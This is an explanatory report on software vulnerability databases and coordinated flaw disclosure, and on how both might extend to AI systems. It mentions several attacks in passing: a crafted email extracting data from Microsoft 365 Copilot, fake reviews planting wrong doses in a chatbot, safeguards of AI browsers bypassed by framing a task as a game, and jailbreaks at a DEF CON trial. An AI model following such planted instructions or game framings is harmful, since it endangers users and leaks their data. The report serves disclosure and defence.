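MITRE's staff first used automated checks to find 9,468 records (24%) whose weakness label seemed too broad or did not fit the keywords in the description. They sent these to the 281 numbering authorities that had published them, and 170 replied, confirming or correcting the labels on 2,459 records. A language model suggested more precise labels. Reviewers did not always accept them, but the model sometimes seemed to pick up technical details in linked documents that a human analyst would probably have missed.

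MITRE then scored each weakness as follows:

frequency = (records with this weakness − fewest for any weakness) / (most for any weakness − fewest for any weakness)

severity = (average CVSS score for this weakness − lowest CVSS score) / (highest CVSS score − lowest CVSS score)

score = frequency × severity × 100

For example, suppose the most common weakness has 7,001 records and the rarest has one, and CVSS scores run from 2 to 10. Three invented weaknesses would score like this:

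| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,001 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50.0 |
| B | 1,401 | 9.0 | 0.20 | 0.875 | 17.5 |
| C | 71 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Weakness C has the maximum severity but gets a very low score because it is rare. MITRE intends this because it thinks the list should not highlight a mistake that developers are not making. However, the formula counts only mistakes that people have discovered and published, so it can undercount a weakness that is common in software but hard to find.

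The scores also cannot show a trend. If the records for weakness A doubled and nothing else changed, the scores of weaknesses B and C would fall by about half, although the ranking would stay the same.

### What the 2025 ranking shows

The table below combines the ranking in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) with a second ranking that MITRE calculated using the same formula but only vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog.

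| Weakness | What goes wrong | Top 25 rank | Rank among exploited | Records in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs outside text as code | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | Outside text changes a database command | 2 | Outside top 10 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | A site accepts a request that its user did not intend | 3 | Outside top 10 | 0 |
| Missing authorization | The program does not check what a user may do | 4 | Outside top 10 | 0 |
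| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside its allotted memory | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Use after free | The program uses memory it has already released | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| OS command injection | Outside text changes an operating system command | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | Anyone can use a sensitive function without logging in | 21 | 4 | 11 |

The two rankings differ a great deal. The Top 25 mainly shows which weaknesses people report. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) described the list as the most critical weaknesses that adversaries exploit, which is not quite right because two of the top four had no known exploited vulnerabilities in the data.

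The ranking of exploited weaknesses depends on detecting attacks, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* warns that some are hard to detect. For example, part of a cross-site request forgery takes place outside the victim organisation's network, so the absence of this weakness from the catalog does not prove that attackers ignore it. The ranking also uses only 182 records, less than 0.5% of the full data set. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that the list stops at ten because below that point a single record can change a weakness's rank.

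MITRE hopes that organisations will use the Top 25 to find what it calls "systemic issues" and to remove whole classes of defect. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA also wants software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source, so that their customers have less to defend against. For example, instead of repairing SQL injections one at a time, a supplier can prevent them throughout its products by adopting a database library that keeps commands separate from outside text. A single CVE record would not justify the cost of that change, but several hundred with the same weakness type might.

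It is harder to tell whether the list has made software safer. On the CWE mailing list, a contributor who signed as Joe listed five weaknesses that have been in the Top 25 since 2009, including cross-site scripting, SQL injection and OS command injection. The rate of these mistakes may still have fallen considerably, because there is far more software now than in 2009 and the ranking does not adjust for the amount of code. Another possibility is that developers ignored the list.

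Changes from one year to the next are just as hard to interpret. SecurityWeek (2025) counts six new entries in the 2025 list, but four of them, including three kinds of buffer overflow, could not have appeared before because MITRE converted every label to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses. It stopped doing so in 2025. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), improper privilege management, which left the list, had 219 records under the new method. It would have had 633, and would probably have stayed on the list, if its narrower subtypes had been included as before.

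Counts of weakness types also depend on who supplies the labels. The share of records whose publisher assigned a weakness type rose from 53% to 67% in a year. One large publisher often assigned both a narrow type and its broader parent, which inflated the broad categories until MITRE removed the duplicates. AI incident databases have the same problem with prolific contributors, but MITRE could detect and correct the distortion in its own data because each record identifies its publisher and the categories have a defined hierarchy.

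### The same labels on a chatbot

The pharmacy chatbot had two problems in the earlier example. It sometimes repeated a wrong dose from an honest customer's review, and an attacker could also plant a dose in a fake review. Applying the published definitions to both, and to the PharmaShop vulnerability, gives these results:

| Label | Order leak in PharmaShop | Fake review in the chatbot | Wrong dose with no attacker |
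|---|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | Yes | Possible | No |
| CPE name | PharmaShop 4.2 | Product name, perhaps no visible version | Product name, perhaps no visible version |
| CWE type | CWE-89 | CWE-1426, unchecked output from generative AI | CWE-1426, arguably |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 7.5 | 4.3 to 6.5 | 0 |
| KEV catalog | Yes, after an attack | Yes, after an attack, if it has a CVE identifier | No |

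A child could receive the same overdose in either of the last two cases, but only the case with an attacker could enter the main databases. That restriction is reasonable for a system designed to help people defend their computers, but it would be a serious gap in a system meant to find out how chatbots harm people.

### Which AI flaws get CVE identifiers

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVE identifiers for problems with machine learning itself. One concerned an email security system from Proofpoint that revealed enough about its model for an outsider to copy it. The other concerned a language model application that could run an attacker's code. CERT/CC published a notice about a comparable flaw in a malware detector from Cylance, but that flaw received no CVE identifier.

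Identifiers for ordinary bugs in AI software, such as the model-building libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, are much more common. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) therefore sorts records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and those that involve attacks on the AI itself. Without this division, a rise in "AI vulnerabilities" could simply mean that more people were checking the libraries for ordinary bugs.

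Flaws in AI applications can now also get CVE identifiers. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is a flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It affected a hosted service, which shows that a flaw can get an identifier even if the product does not run on the customer's computer.

Even specialists are still unsure which cases deserve a CVE identifier. When an AI working group within the CVE Program (2025) asked its members, it got "surprisingly mixed results". The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook from the same group, which covers prompt injection and model files that can run code when loaded. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

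That emphasis makes sense for security, because an application's developer can limit what an attacker gains even if the model remains easy to fool. But the emphasis could hide a cause that several products share, unless the records also name the model.

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel list called *Common Flaws and Exposures* for problems that fall outside CVE's definition. This seems better than widening CVE. A security team installing urgent updates has no use for thousands of records about biased hiring tools, and the CVE Program already has more records than it can easily manage. The parallel list could still copy CVE's format and use CVE identifiers for flaws that have them.

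### Versions that users cannot see

A CPE name works because the retailer can look up which version of PharmaShop it has installed. The chain's customers cannot look up which version of a chatbot they are using, and the chain may not be able to either if its supplier updates the model remotely.

Even when users know which model they have, developers need more than its name to fix a flaw. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need the model, version and access route, as well as the user's location because laws differ. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave users to enter the other details in an open text box.

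A useful identifier would have to cover the chatbot's instructions, sources and tools as well as the version of its model. If the chain added customer reviews to the sources, for example, the chatbot's answers could become dangerous with no change to the model. The company running the product could publish a new identifier whenever any of these parts changed. Until companies do that, a report should at least include the product and the exact time of the conversation, which the company can match to its own records.

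At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to connect a flaw in one software component to all the products that contain it. Customers then get false alarms, which staff have to check by hand. AI products have the same problem whenever one company builds on another's model.

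Hosting also gives suppliers less reason to publish a record. Retailers need to know about the PharmaShop vulnerability so that they can install an update, but when a supplier repairs a hosted chatbot, its customers have nothing to install. The record is just as valuable to someone looking for patterns, and perhaps more so, because outsiders can't reproduce the flaw after the repair.

### Weakness types for AI

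CWE is further along than CVE in covering AI. Among its entries are:

- *CWE-1039*: a recognition system does not detect or properly handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- *CWE-1426*: a product does not adequately check what a generative model produces.
- *CWE-1427*: a product builds prompts in a way that lets a language model confuse outside text with the developer's instructions.
- *CWE-1434*: a product uses insecure settings for running a generative model, such as a setting that makes its output too random.

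CWE-1426 goes beyond traditional security because it includes output that breaks a product's content policy, so it arguably covers the wrong dose even without an attacker.

In April 2026, CWE 4.20 added a view that gathers the weaknesses related to AI products, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The release contained no new weaknesses, so the view only made existing entries easier to find. Version 5.0, released on 28 October, has 956 weaknesses in total and can also record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises or in which developers can detect it. An analyst could use this to separate mistakes in training from mistakes in deployment, if the person filing the record can tell them apart.

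The main difficulty with applying CWE to AI is that the cause of a flaw can be hard to identify. An engineer can point to the line of code that causes an SQL injection, but if a model gives worse medical advice in Spanish, the cause might be the training data, the instructions, the translated product labels or some combination, and nobody may ever find out. CWE-1426 describes a missing check instead of the reason for the bad output. That suggests a remedy, but it would also put a wrong dose and a leaked secret under the same type.

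Language models may help with some of the labelling. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the July forum that they are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact weakness type. They often choose the right family of weaknesses but the wrong type within it. Okeke's research relied on existing labels, which may contain errors, so some of the models' apparent mistakes could be correct answers. A model could still narrow the options, and someone who knows the product could make the final choice.

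The AVID and OWASP categories cover some problems that CWE leaves out, but no classification of AI harms is generally accepted. Cattell and colleagues find CWE's history encouraging because CWE began by merging several earlier lists.

### Severity when a failure is occasional

CVSS is the hardest of the five labels to adapt. Anyone can post a fake review, but the attack works only if a customer then asks about the medicine. This need for user interaction lowers the exploitability score from 3.9 to 2.8. The base score is 6.5 if the analyst rates the damage to integrity as high, and 4.3 if they rate it as low. Both scores are "medium", and both are lower than the score for a leak of customers' orders, even though the attack could kill a child. CVSS 4.0 has an optional field for risks to human safety, but it does not affect the base score.

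Another problem is that AI flaws can be intermittent. PharmaShop 4.2 is vulnerable every time, while a chatbot might give a wrong dose once in 50 answers. Staff who repeat the customer's question ten times then have an 82% chance of seeing no error, and they may close the report because they can't reproduce it. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a company could reject a valid report by asserting that its system is working within normal limits, which outsiders can't check.

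Partial fixes cause similar trouble. Suppose the supplier changes the model and wrong doses fall to one in 500 answers. A CVE record marks each version as affected or unaffected. Marking the new version "affected" would hide a large improvement, but marking it "unaffected" would be false. Testing such a fix also takes more work than rerunning the original question once, because staff would need about 1,500 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 500.

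A record of an AI flaw should therefore include the number of attempts, the number of failures and the questions used, before and after any fix. A later analyst could then combine the numbers across reports or repeat the test on a new version, which a single severity score does not allow.

The severity of a failure also depends on the product in which it occurs. A model that confuses milligrams with millilitres does little damage in a game but a great deal in a pharmacy. CVSS partly accounts for this by letting organisations adjust a base score to their own circumstances. For a general-purpose model, these adjustments would probably matter more than the base score, so each company that builds a product on the model would have to make its own assessment.

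An OWASP project has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines a CVSS score with ratings of traits that can make an agent more dangerous, such as its autonomy and access to tools. This would help distinguish a flaw in an agent that can delete a database from the same flaw in a chatbot that can only produce text. But these ratings do not measure how often an agent fails, and a score based on CVSS is still poorly suited to harm that involves no attacker.

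The CVE Program favours adding information about decisions. It recommends an existing method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which produces a decision such as "fix this immediately" instead of a number. This may suit AI flaws better because the method's questions can cover who uses the system and what happens if the system is wrong.

Erick Galinkin of the chip company NVIDIA told the July forum that language models can inflate severity when people ask them directly for a score. The models may do better when they assess each CVSS attribute against written criteria.

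The idea behind the KEV catalog transfers to AI more easily than CVSS does. A database of AI flaws could mark those known to have harmed someone, with or without an attacker, and link each one to the incident. An unmarked flaw could still have caused harm that nobody detected, just as KEV omits vulnerabilities whose exploitation has gone undetected, so the lack of a mark would be weak evidence of safety.

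### Record numbers of vulnerabilities in 2026

The software databases also show how much work it takes to keep such records useful. The number of new CVE records has grown faster than experts predicted. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that FIRST forecast about 50,000 for 2026 and that Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, later forecast 70,135. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that there were already more than 67,000 by mid-September and that the forecast for the full year had reached 96,000, about twice the 48,171 of 2025.

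O'Flaherty attributes much of the growth to researchers who use AI to find vulnerabilities, though most of the resulting records probably don't concern AI products. Gamblin argued at the July forum that the growth should not cause panic, partly because more organisations now issue identifiers and so document problems that nobody would have recorded before. A doubling of CVE records therefore doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous.

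The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), has had to give up trying to add product names, severity scores and other details to every CVE record. NIST (2026) says that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. At the 2025 pace, they would process fewer than half of the records forecast for 2026.

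Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that since 15 April 2026 the database has given priority to vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. The database still lists other vulnerabilities, but with no scheduled date for adding the extra details. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the publisher has supplied one. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) presents the change as an admission that the database's analysts can't keep up with the volume.

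If PharmaShop is not in any of the priority groups, its vulnerability will still get an identifier. But a retailer's scanning tool may not find the vulnerability unless the supplier or the numbering authority provides a usable product name.

The priorities are sensible for defence, but they will skew statistics because the fully labelled records will increasingly describe government software and vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Labelling a small random sample of the remaining records would help, as it would for the partly labelled AI incident databases.

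### Reports written by AI

More than 700 people registered for the July forum, and some participants said the number of reports they received had grown tenfold or more. Many complained about duplicates, false positives and evidence invented by a model. Reports that are obviously poor are becoming rarer, but this can make the work harder because a wrong report may now look as professional as a correct one. People under strain were probably more likely to attend and answer, so the responses do not measure the average workload.

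AI also does some of the extra work. Participants use it to reproduce problems, draft CVE records and add missing details. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-generated fixes discussed there needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. Overall, though, participants thought the volume had grown faster than these tools could handle, and volunteers who maintain open-source software reported little relief.

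People who run databases of AI flaws should expect the same. Someone can already instruct an agent to question a chatbot thousands of times and report every doubtful answer. Staff could calculate failure rates from those reports, which they can't do from user complaints, if the agent also recorded the attempts that went well. If it submitted only the failures, each in a separate and well-written report, the staff would be overwhelmed and learn little.

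The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant to shift some of the work to the companies whose models find the vulnerabilities. For six months, participating AI companies can issue identifiers for vulnerabilities they discover in other organisations' software. They have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, supply a complete weakness type, identify the affected versions as well as they can and check for duplicates. They should not issue an identifier if the problem has no meaningful real-world relevance.

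A participating company cannot issue identifiers for products whose supplier is itself a numbering authority. If the supplier is not one, the company must contact it first and can publish a record after 72 hours if no other authority has done so. After the pilot, the program will review the results and the burden the pilot created. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August show that the board also planned a small group to examine duplicates, credit for discoveries and the limits of each authority's scope.

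The pilot's requirements for evidence and labels would be worth copying for AI flaws, because a reporter who has just run a test can record the version and the number of attempts far more easily than an analyst can reconstruct them later. The requirements should apply only to organisations that submit in bulk, because a parent whose child received the wrong dose can't supply a weakness type and so couldn't submit a form that required one.

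### Paying for a shared list

The CVE list also depends on one main funder. In 2025 it nearly lost its US government funding before a last-minute reprieve, and O'Flaherty notes that many experts criticised the program as a single point of failure. A year later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* on a plan to write CISA's role in the program into law through the annual defence bill. CISA officials had reservations about going too far, and warned in August that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

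In September CISA published its own plan for better records, which covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of the records. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical because the plan did not solve the problem of software identifiers and CISA had not released the baseline measurements needed to show progress. After 27 years, the organisations behind the most established list of software flaws are still working out how to name the affected products. AI databases have a fraction of the staff and products that are harder to name, so they would benefit from settling on a version identifier before they collect many more reports.

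## Coordinated disclosure and shared report forms

A version identifier helps only if reports reach someone who records it. For about 30 years, software security has had procedures for passing on reports, and several projects have tried to adapt them to AI. The people who designed these procedures wanted each flaw fixed, so data about patterns are mostly a by-product.

### From private report to publication

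Security coordinators follow a procedure called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Suppose a researcher finds that the pharmacy chatbot ignores its dose filter when a customer presents the question as a game. The disclosure would go through five steps:

1. *Private report.* The researcher describes the trick to the pharmacy chain or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and doesn't post it online.
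2. *Triage.* Staff check whether the report is valid, how urgent it is, who should handle it and whether someone has already reported the same thing.
3. *Notice to everyone affected.* The coordinator contacts the chain's supplier, the other chains that use the chatbot and the company that built the underlying model.
4. *Time to fix.* The companies repair their products while the researcher keeps quiet. A common limit is 90 days.
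5. *Publication.* When the time is up, the researcher or the coordinator publishes a description, often with a CVE identifier.

Cattell and colleagues give the example of researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and waited 90 days before publishing their attack.

Notifying everyone is especially hard when a flaw affects several developers' products. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) describes one such flaw, found by the security company LayerX. LayerX bypassed the safeguards of AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, by presenting a task as a game. A browser could then try to hack a website. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem. Someone who had found the trick in one browser might never have tried it in the others.

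The order of notification also matters, because a company that publishes its fix early can reveal the flaw to people who want to attack other affected products. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds in software lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first.

### What disclosure records and what it hides

Triage removes duplicates, leaving roughly one public entry per vulnerability, so analysts can count distinct flaws. Recipients need the same basic facts to act on any report, which encourages common fields. CERT/CC now publishes its notices in a machine-readable format. Publication also creates an archive that outsiders can study years later, and MITRE needs such an archive to rank software weaknesses.

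If 300 customers report an AI system's wrong doses and staff close 299 of the reports as duplicates, the archive shows one flaw but not how many people encountered it. Staff should instead link each duplicate to the first report, much as an incident database links variants.

Secrecy protects users until a flaw is fixed, but at AI companies it may never end. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, many companies have no official way to report jailbreaks. Those that do almost always require a non-disclosure agreement that indefinitely prevents the researcher from telling governments or other developers. The companies also grade severity by their own unpublished rules, so a flaw in the top category at one company may count as minor at another. An analyst could not compare those grades even if the companies pooled their records.

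AI bug bounties with a narrow scope leave gaps in the records. Longpre and colleagues note that many exclude bias and misinformation, and that some are open only to invited researchers. In 2024, Microsoft's programme excluded prompt injection unless it reached another user's privileged information. A programme may therefore have few reports of bias only because it did not accept them.

Bounties that pay only for the first report of a flaw discourage repeat reports. Bounties also attract machine-written reports, which Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, describes as overloading security teams and breaking bounty programmes.

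The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, ended their bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after a flood of reports about bugs that did not exist, but reports kept coming. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, writes that their quality has since improved, but that each still takes hours or days to assess and that duplicates arrive because several people run the same tools. Duplicates are also a problem for statistics, because five reports from people running the same scanner on the same product are closer to one observation than to five.

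### Model cards, appeals and common use

Cattell and colleagues proposed *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure* in 2024 to extend the security procedure to problems such as bias. A reporter submits a set of inputs and outputs that the model should not have produced, and argues that they contradict the model card. Company staff check that the examples support the report, then decide whether the problem is within the card's scope and violates its stated intent. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel.

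The card therefore has to be specific. Under *intent*, the company states what the system is for and how well it should work. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a company promising that its malware detector will flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000 and miss no more than one malicious file in ten. Under *scope*, the company lists known problems that it cannot or will not fix within the next year. The card covers the whole product, because a filter may block hate speech that the underlying model would produce on its own.

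Relying on the card makes companies harder to compare, because a company that promises little will have few flaws. For example, Mistral released a base model for others to build on and gave it a sparse card, so behaviour that would count as a flaw in a more fully documented model might not count as one in Mistral's. Analysts should not use the number of accepted flaws to judge which company's model is safer.

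*Automatic verification* means that software reruns the submitted examples, first to confirm the problem and later to check whether it has come back. If the pharmacy chain reran 200 saved questions after each update and got 12 wrong doses, then 1, then 9, it would not need a new complaint to know that the fault had returned.

The scope can also grow. Suppose the pharmacy's card covers only medicines for people, but 8% of customers ask about doses for their pets. Under the *common use* clause, the company sets a threshold, such as 5% of users, and checks every quarter or half-year which uses have passed it. Wrong doses for pets would then become reportable. The company would have to disclose usage data it might prefer to keep private, because nobody else could check the 8% without it. An analyst would also need the date of the change, because accepted reports would rise even if the chatbot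 had not become worse.

### A bias report built on unrepresentative samples

The panel is most useful when the failures in a report are real but less common than the reporter claims. Suppose the pharmacy promises in its card that no more than 1% of dose answers are wrong in any language. A reporter submits 40 Spanish conversations taken from a forum where customers post the chatbot's worst answers. Twenty of them contain a wrong dose, and the reporter concludes that the chatbot gives Spanish speakers a wrong dose half the time.

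The company can reject this report on statistical grounds. If the reporter appeals, the panel can ask the company for data to support the rejection, and can examine confidential records without sharing them with the reporter. Suppose the company produces a random sample of 5,000 dose answers in Spanish. If 30 are wrong, the rate is 0.6% and the rejection stands. If 150 are wrong, the rate is 3%, and the panel can recognise the flaw even though the reporter's evidence was weak.

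The company has a stake in which answers enter the sample and which count as wrong, but Cattell and colleagues do not say who should make these decisions. The panel should draw the sample itself and have an independent pharmacist check the answers. The panel also has to interpret promises that no model could meet. If a card for a hiring model promises no bias at all, even a tiny difference between groups breaks that promise. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the panel might not officially recognise a difference within industry standards.

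Collecting more reports does not solve the sampling problem. A hundred reports based on the same forum would still produce an estimated failure rate of about 50%, with a smaller margin of error. The rejected report is still worth keeping because its 20 wrong doses are real and could help an engineer find the cause.

### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, organisers tested the proposal at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, running with a filter called WildGuard. The model card contained deliberately exaggerated claims, including support for all common uses of language models, so that participants would have plenty to report. Over two days they wrote 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

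A panel assessed whether each flaw was significant, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the card. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw. During the first day, it introduced two prizes: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel had stopped paying the smaller prize for jailbreaks by the end of the day.

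One security engineer began with single jailbreaks, was frustrated when the panel changed the rules, and then learned to demonstrate general failures. The engineer earned $2,350, almost a third of the total payout. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. They recommend rewarding single examples within limits while building the programme around systematic flaws. This is a sensible change to the usual bounty because it pays people to collect the evidence needed to find patterns.

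While processing the reports, the panel also discovered that when WildGuard detected a problem, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the harmful answer outright. OLMo could still answer. Many of the reports stemmed directly or indirectly from this one setting, which the participants could not see.

The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. The panel could use the logs to count attempts as well as failures. Those counts would still not give the failure rate in ordinary use, because hackers choose prompts they expect to work.

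Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the model card to exclude legal advice. This warns users who read the card, but the model stayed the same. Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw depends on the card, so invented legal advice would no longer count as one. A database should therefore record whether a company resolved a flaw by changing the product or by changing its description. Otherwise, the number of recorded flaws could fall while the same failure continued.

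The trial did not test the independent panel, because the people who judged the reports came mainly from OLMo's developer and its safety partner. Volunteers helped participants make their case. The reports were also unusually easy to judge, since most participants were hackers with similar interests. A company with millions of customers would need specialists in medicine, law and many languages to judge reports, or would have to tell people not to use its product in those areas.

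### Twelve reporting forms

Most people who find a flaw are not at a conference with a help desk. For FLARE-AI, their proposed shared reporting system, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, mostly between July 2025 and January 2026. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, counting optional ones. The table shows some of the differences:

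| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordination | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bugs | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE, attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
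| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |

A "yes" under coordination means only that the organisation has a process, which it may not use often. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had gone public or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

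The differences create extra work for conscientious reporters. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. If a researcher gives up after the first form, the other 11 organisations don't hear about the flaw, and an analyst who later counts reports will underestimate how many products it affects.

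### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and some security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail. The form therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only those relevant to the case.

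The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine whether the report concerns an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. If the answer to the third is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing the evidence can be illegal.

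The form also has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. Academic researchers had pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions. But the experts consulted were mostly from North America and Europe, and none of the groups listed was made up of ordinary users or people harmed by AI. A pharmacist or parent might struggle with questions that worked well for security researchers.

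FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that lets software recognise what each entry means and how entries relate. For example, the file can link a model's name to its developer and version. FLARE-AI can also convert the report into formats that CERT/CC and the AI Vulnerability Database use. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or select recipients from a list FLARE-AI suggests. If a report names a model, the list includes the model's developer as well as relevant coordinators and databases.

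The fields most useful for statistics, including those for measurements of how often the failure occurs, are optional. The published sample report gives prevalence only as "uncommon", which an analyst cannot combine with other reports. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Two boxes, for the number of attempts and the number of failures, would collect this without putting off someone who had tried only once.

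### Adoption since the launch

FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Anyone could fill in the form, but at launch the software delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues were still building the connections to other recipients.

One connection is to CERT/CC's existing disclosure platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and suppliers. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notices. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, expects this to reveal weaknesses shared by several products, which people reporting a problem in one product aren't looking for. This is the most promising part of the system for universal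 flaws, at least when they are security problems.

Neither account covers how many people have used the form or whether a report has led to a fix. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and response speed to future research. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes have to cope with large numbers of minor reports and need backing from credible organisations. FLARE-AI has credible partners, but if it makes reporting as easy as intended, it will add to the number of minor reports.

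### Finding patterns without a central store

Knight compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a website that compiles users' reports of internet outages. Downdetector can show a sudden rise in reports because it holds them all, but FLARE-AI has no central store. If hundreds of parents used its form in one day to report wrong doses, its operators could not see the rise.

The recipients would have to pool their reports to find the pattern. Suppose 100 people report that a model confuses milligrams with millilitres. The developer receives 60 of the reports, CERT/CC 30 and the AI Incident Database 40. No recipient has all of them, and adding the totals gives 130 because some people chose more than one recipient. The sample report has a unique identifier, so recipients could remove the 30 extra copies if they all kept it. But some recipients convert reports to their own formats and keep only the fields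 they need, so they could easily lose the identifier.

It is harder to recognise that the remaining 100 reports describe one flaw. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested that software compare the reports' meaning instead of their exact words. Comparing meaning could also merge reports of two different flaws that look alike, such as a unit error and a dose copied from a customer review, so software should propose links for a person to confirm.

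*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes disclosure centres where organisations subscribe to tags and receive the matching reports. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. This would help Meta find repeated failures in Llama, but not discover that a competitor's model fails in the same way.

A central store of reports would make all of these comparisons easier, but it would also list ways to attack many companies' products, including through flaws that haven't been fixed. Reports can also contain private conversations about health, or identify an employee who reported an employer. Longpre and colleagues cite attackers as a risk of centralising information, and count the lack of central storage among FLARE-AI's safeguards.

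That safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a report sent to ten organisations could leak from the least secure of them. A theft from a central store would still be worse, since the thief would get every report at once.

A shared index would be a reasonable compromise. It could hold each report's identifier, date, product, version, type of flaw, and numbers of attempts and failures, while recipients kept the prompts, evidence and contact details. Entries about unrepaired vulnerabilities could stay restricted until publication. An analyst who noticed a cluster of similar reports could ask the recipients for more detail.

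Such an index would be good at finding flaws that recur across versions or products, but worse at finding groups that a system harms more than others. Finding those groups would require details such as age, language or location, which can identify a person when there are few reports. Recipients could keep these details private and share only counts for groups above a minimum size, but small groups would then be the last to appear in the shared counts.

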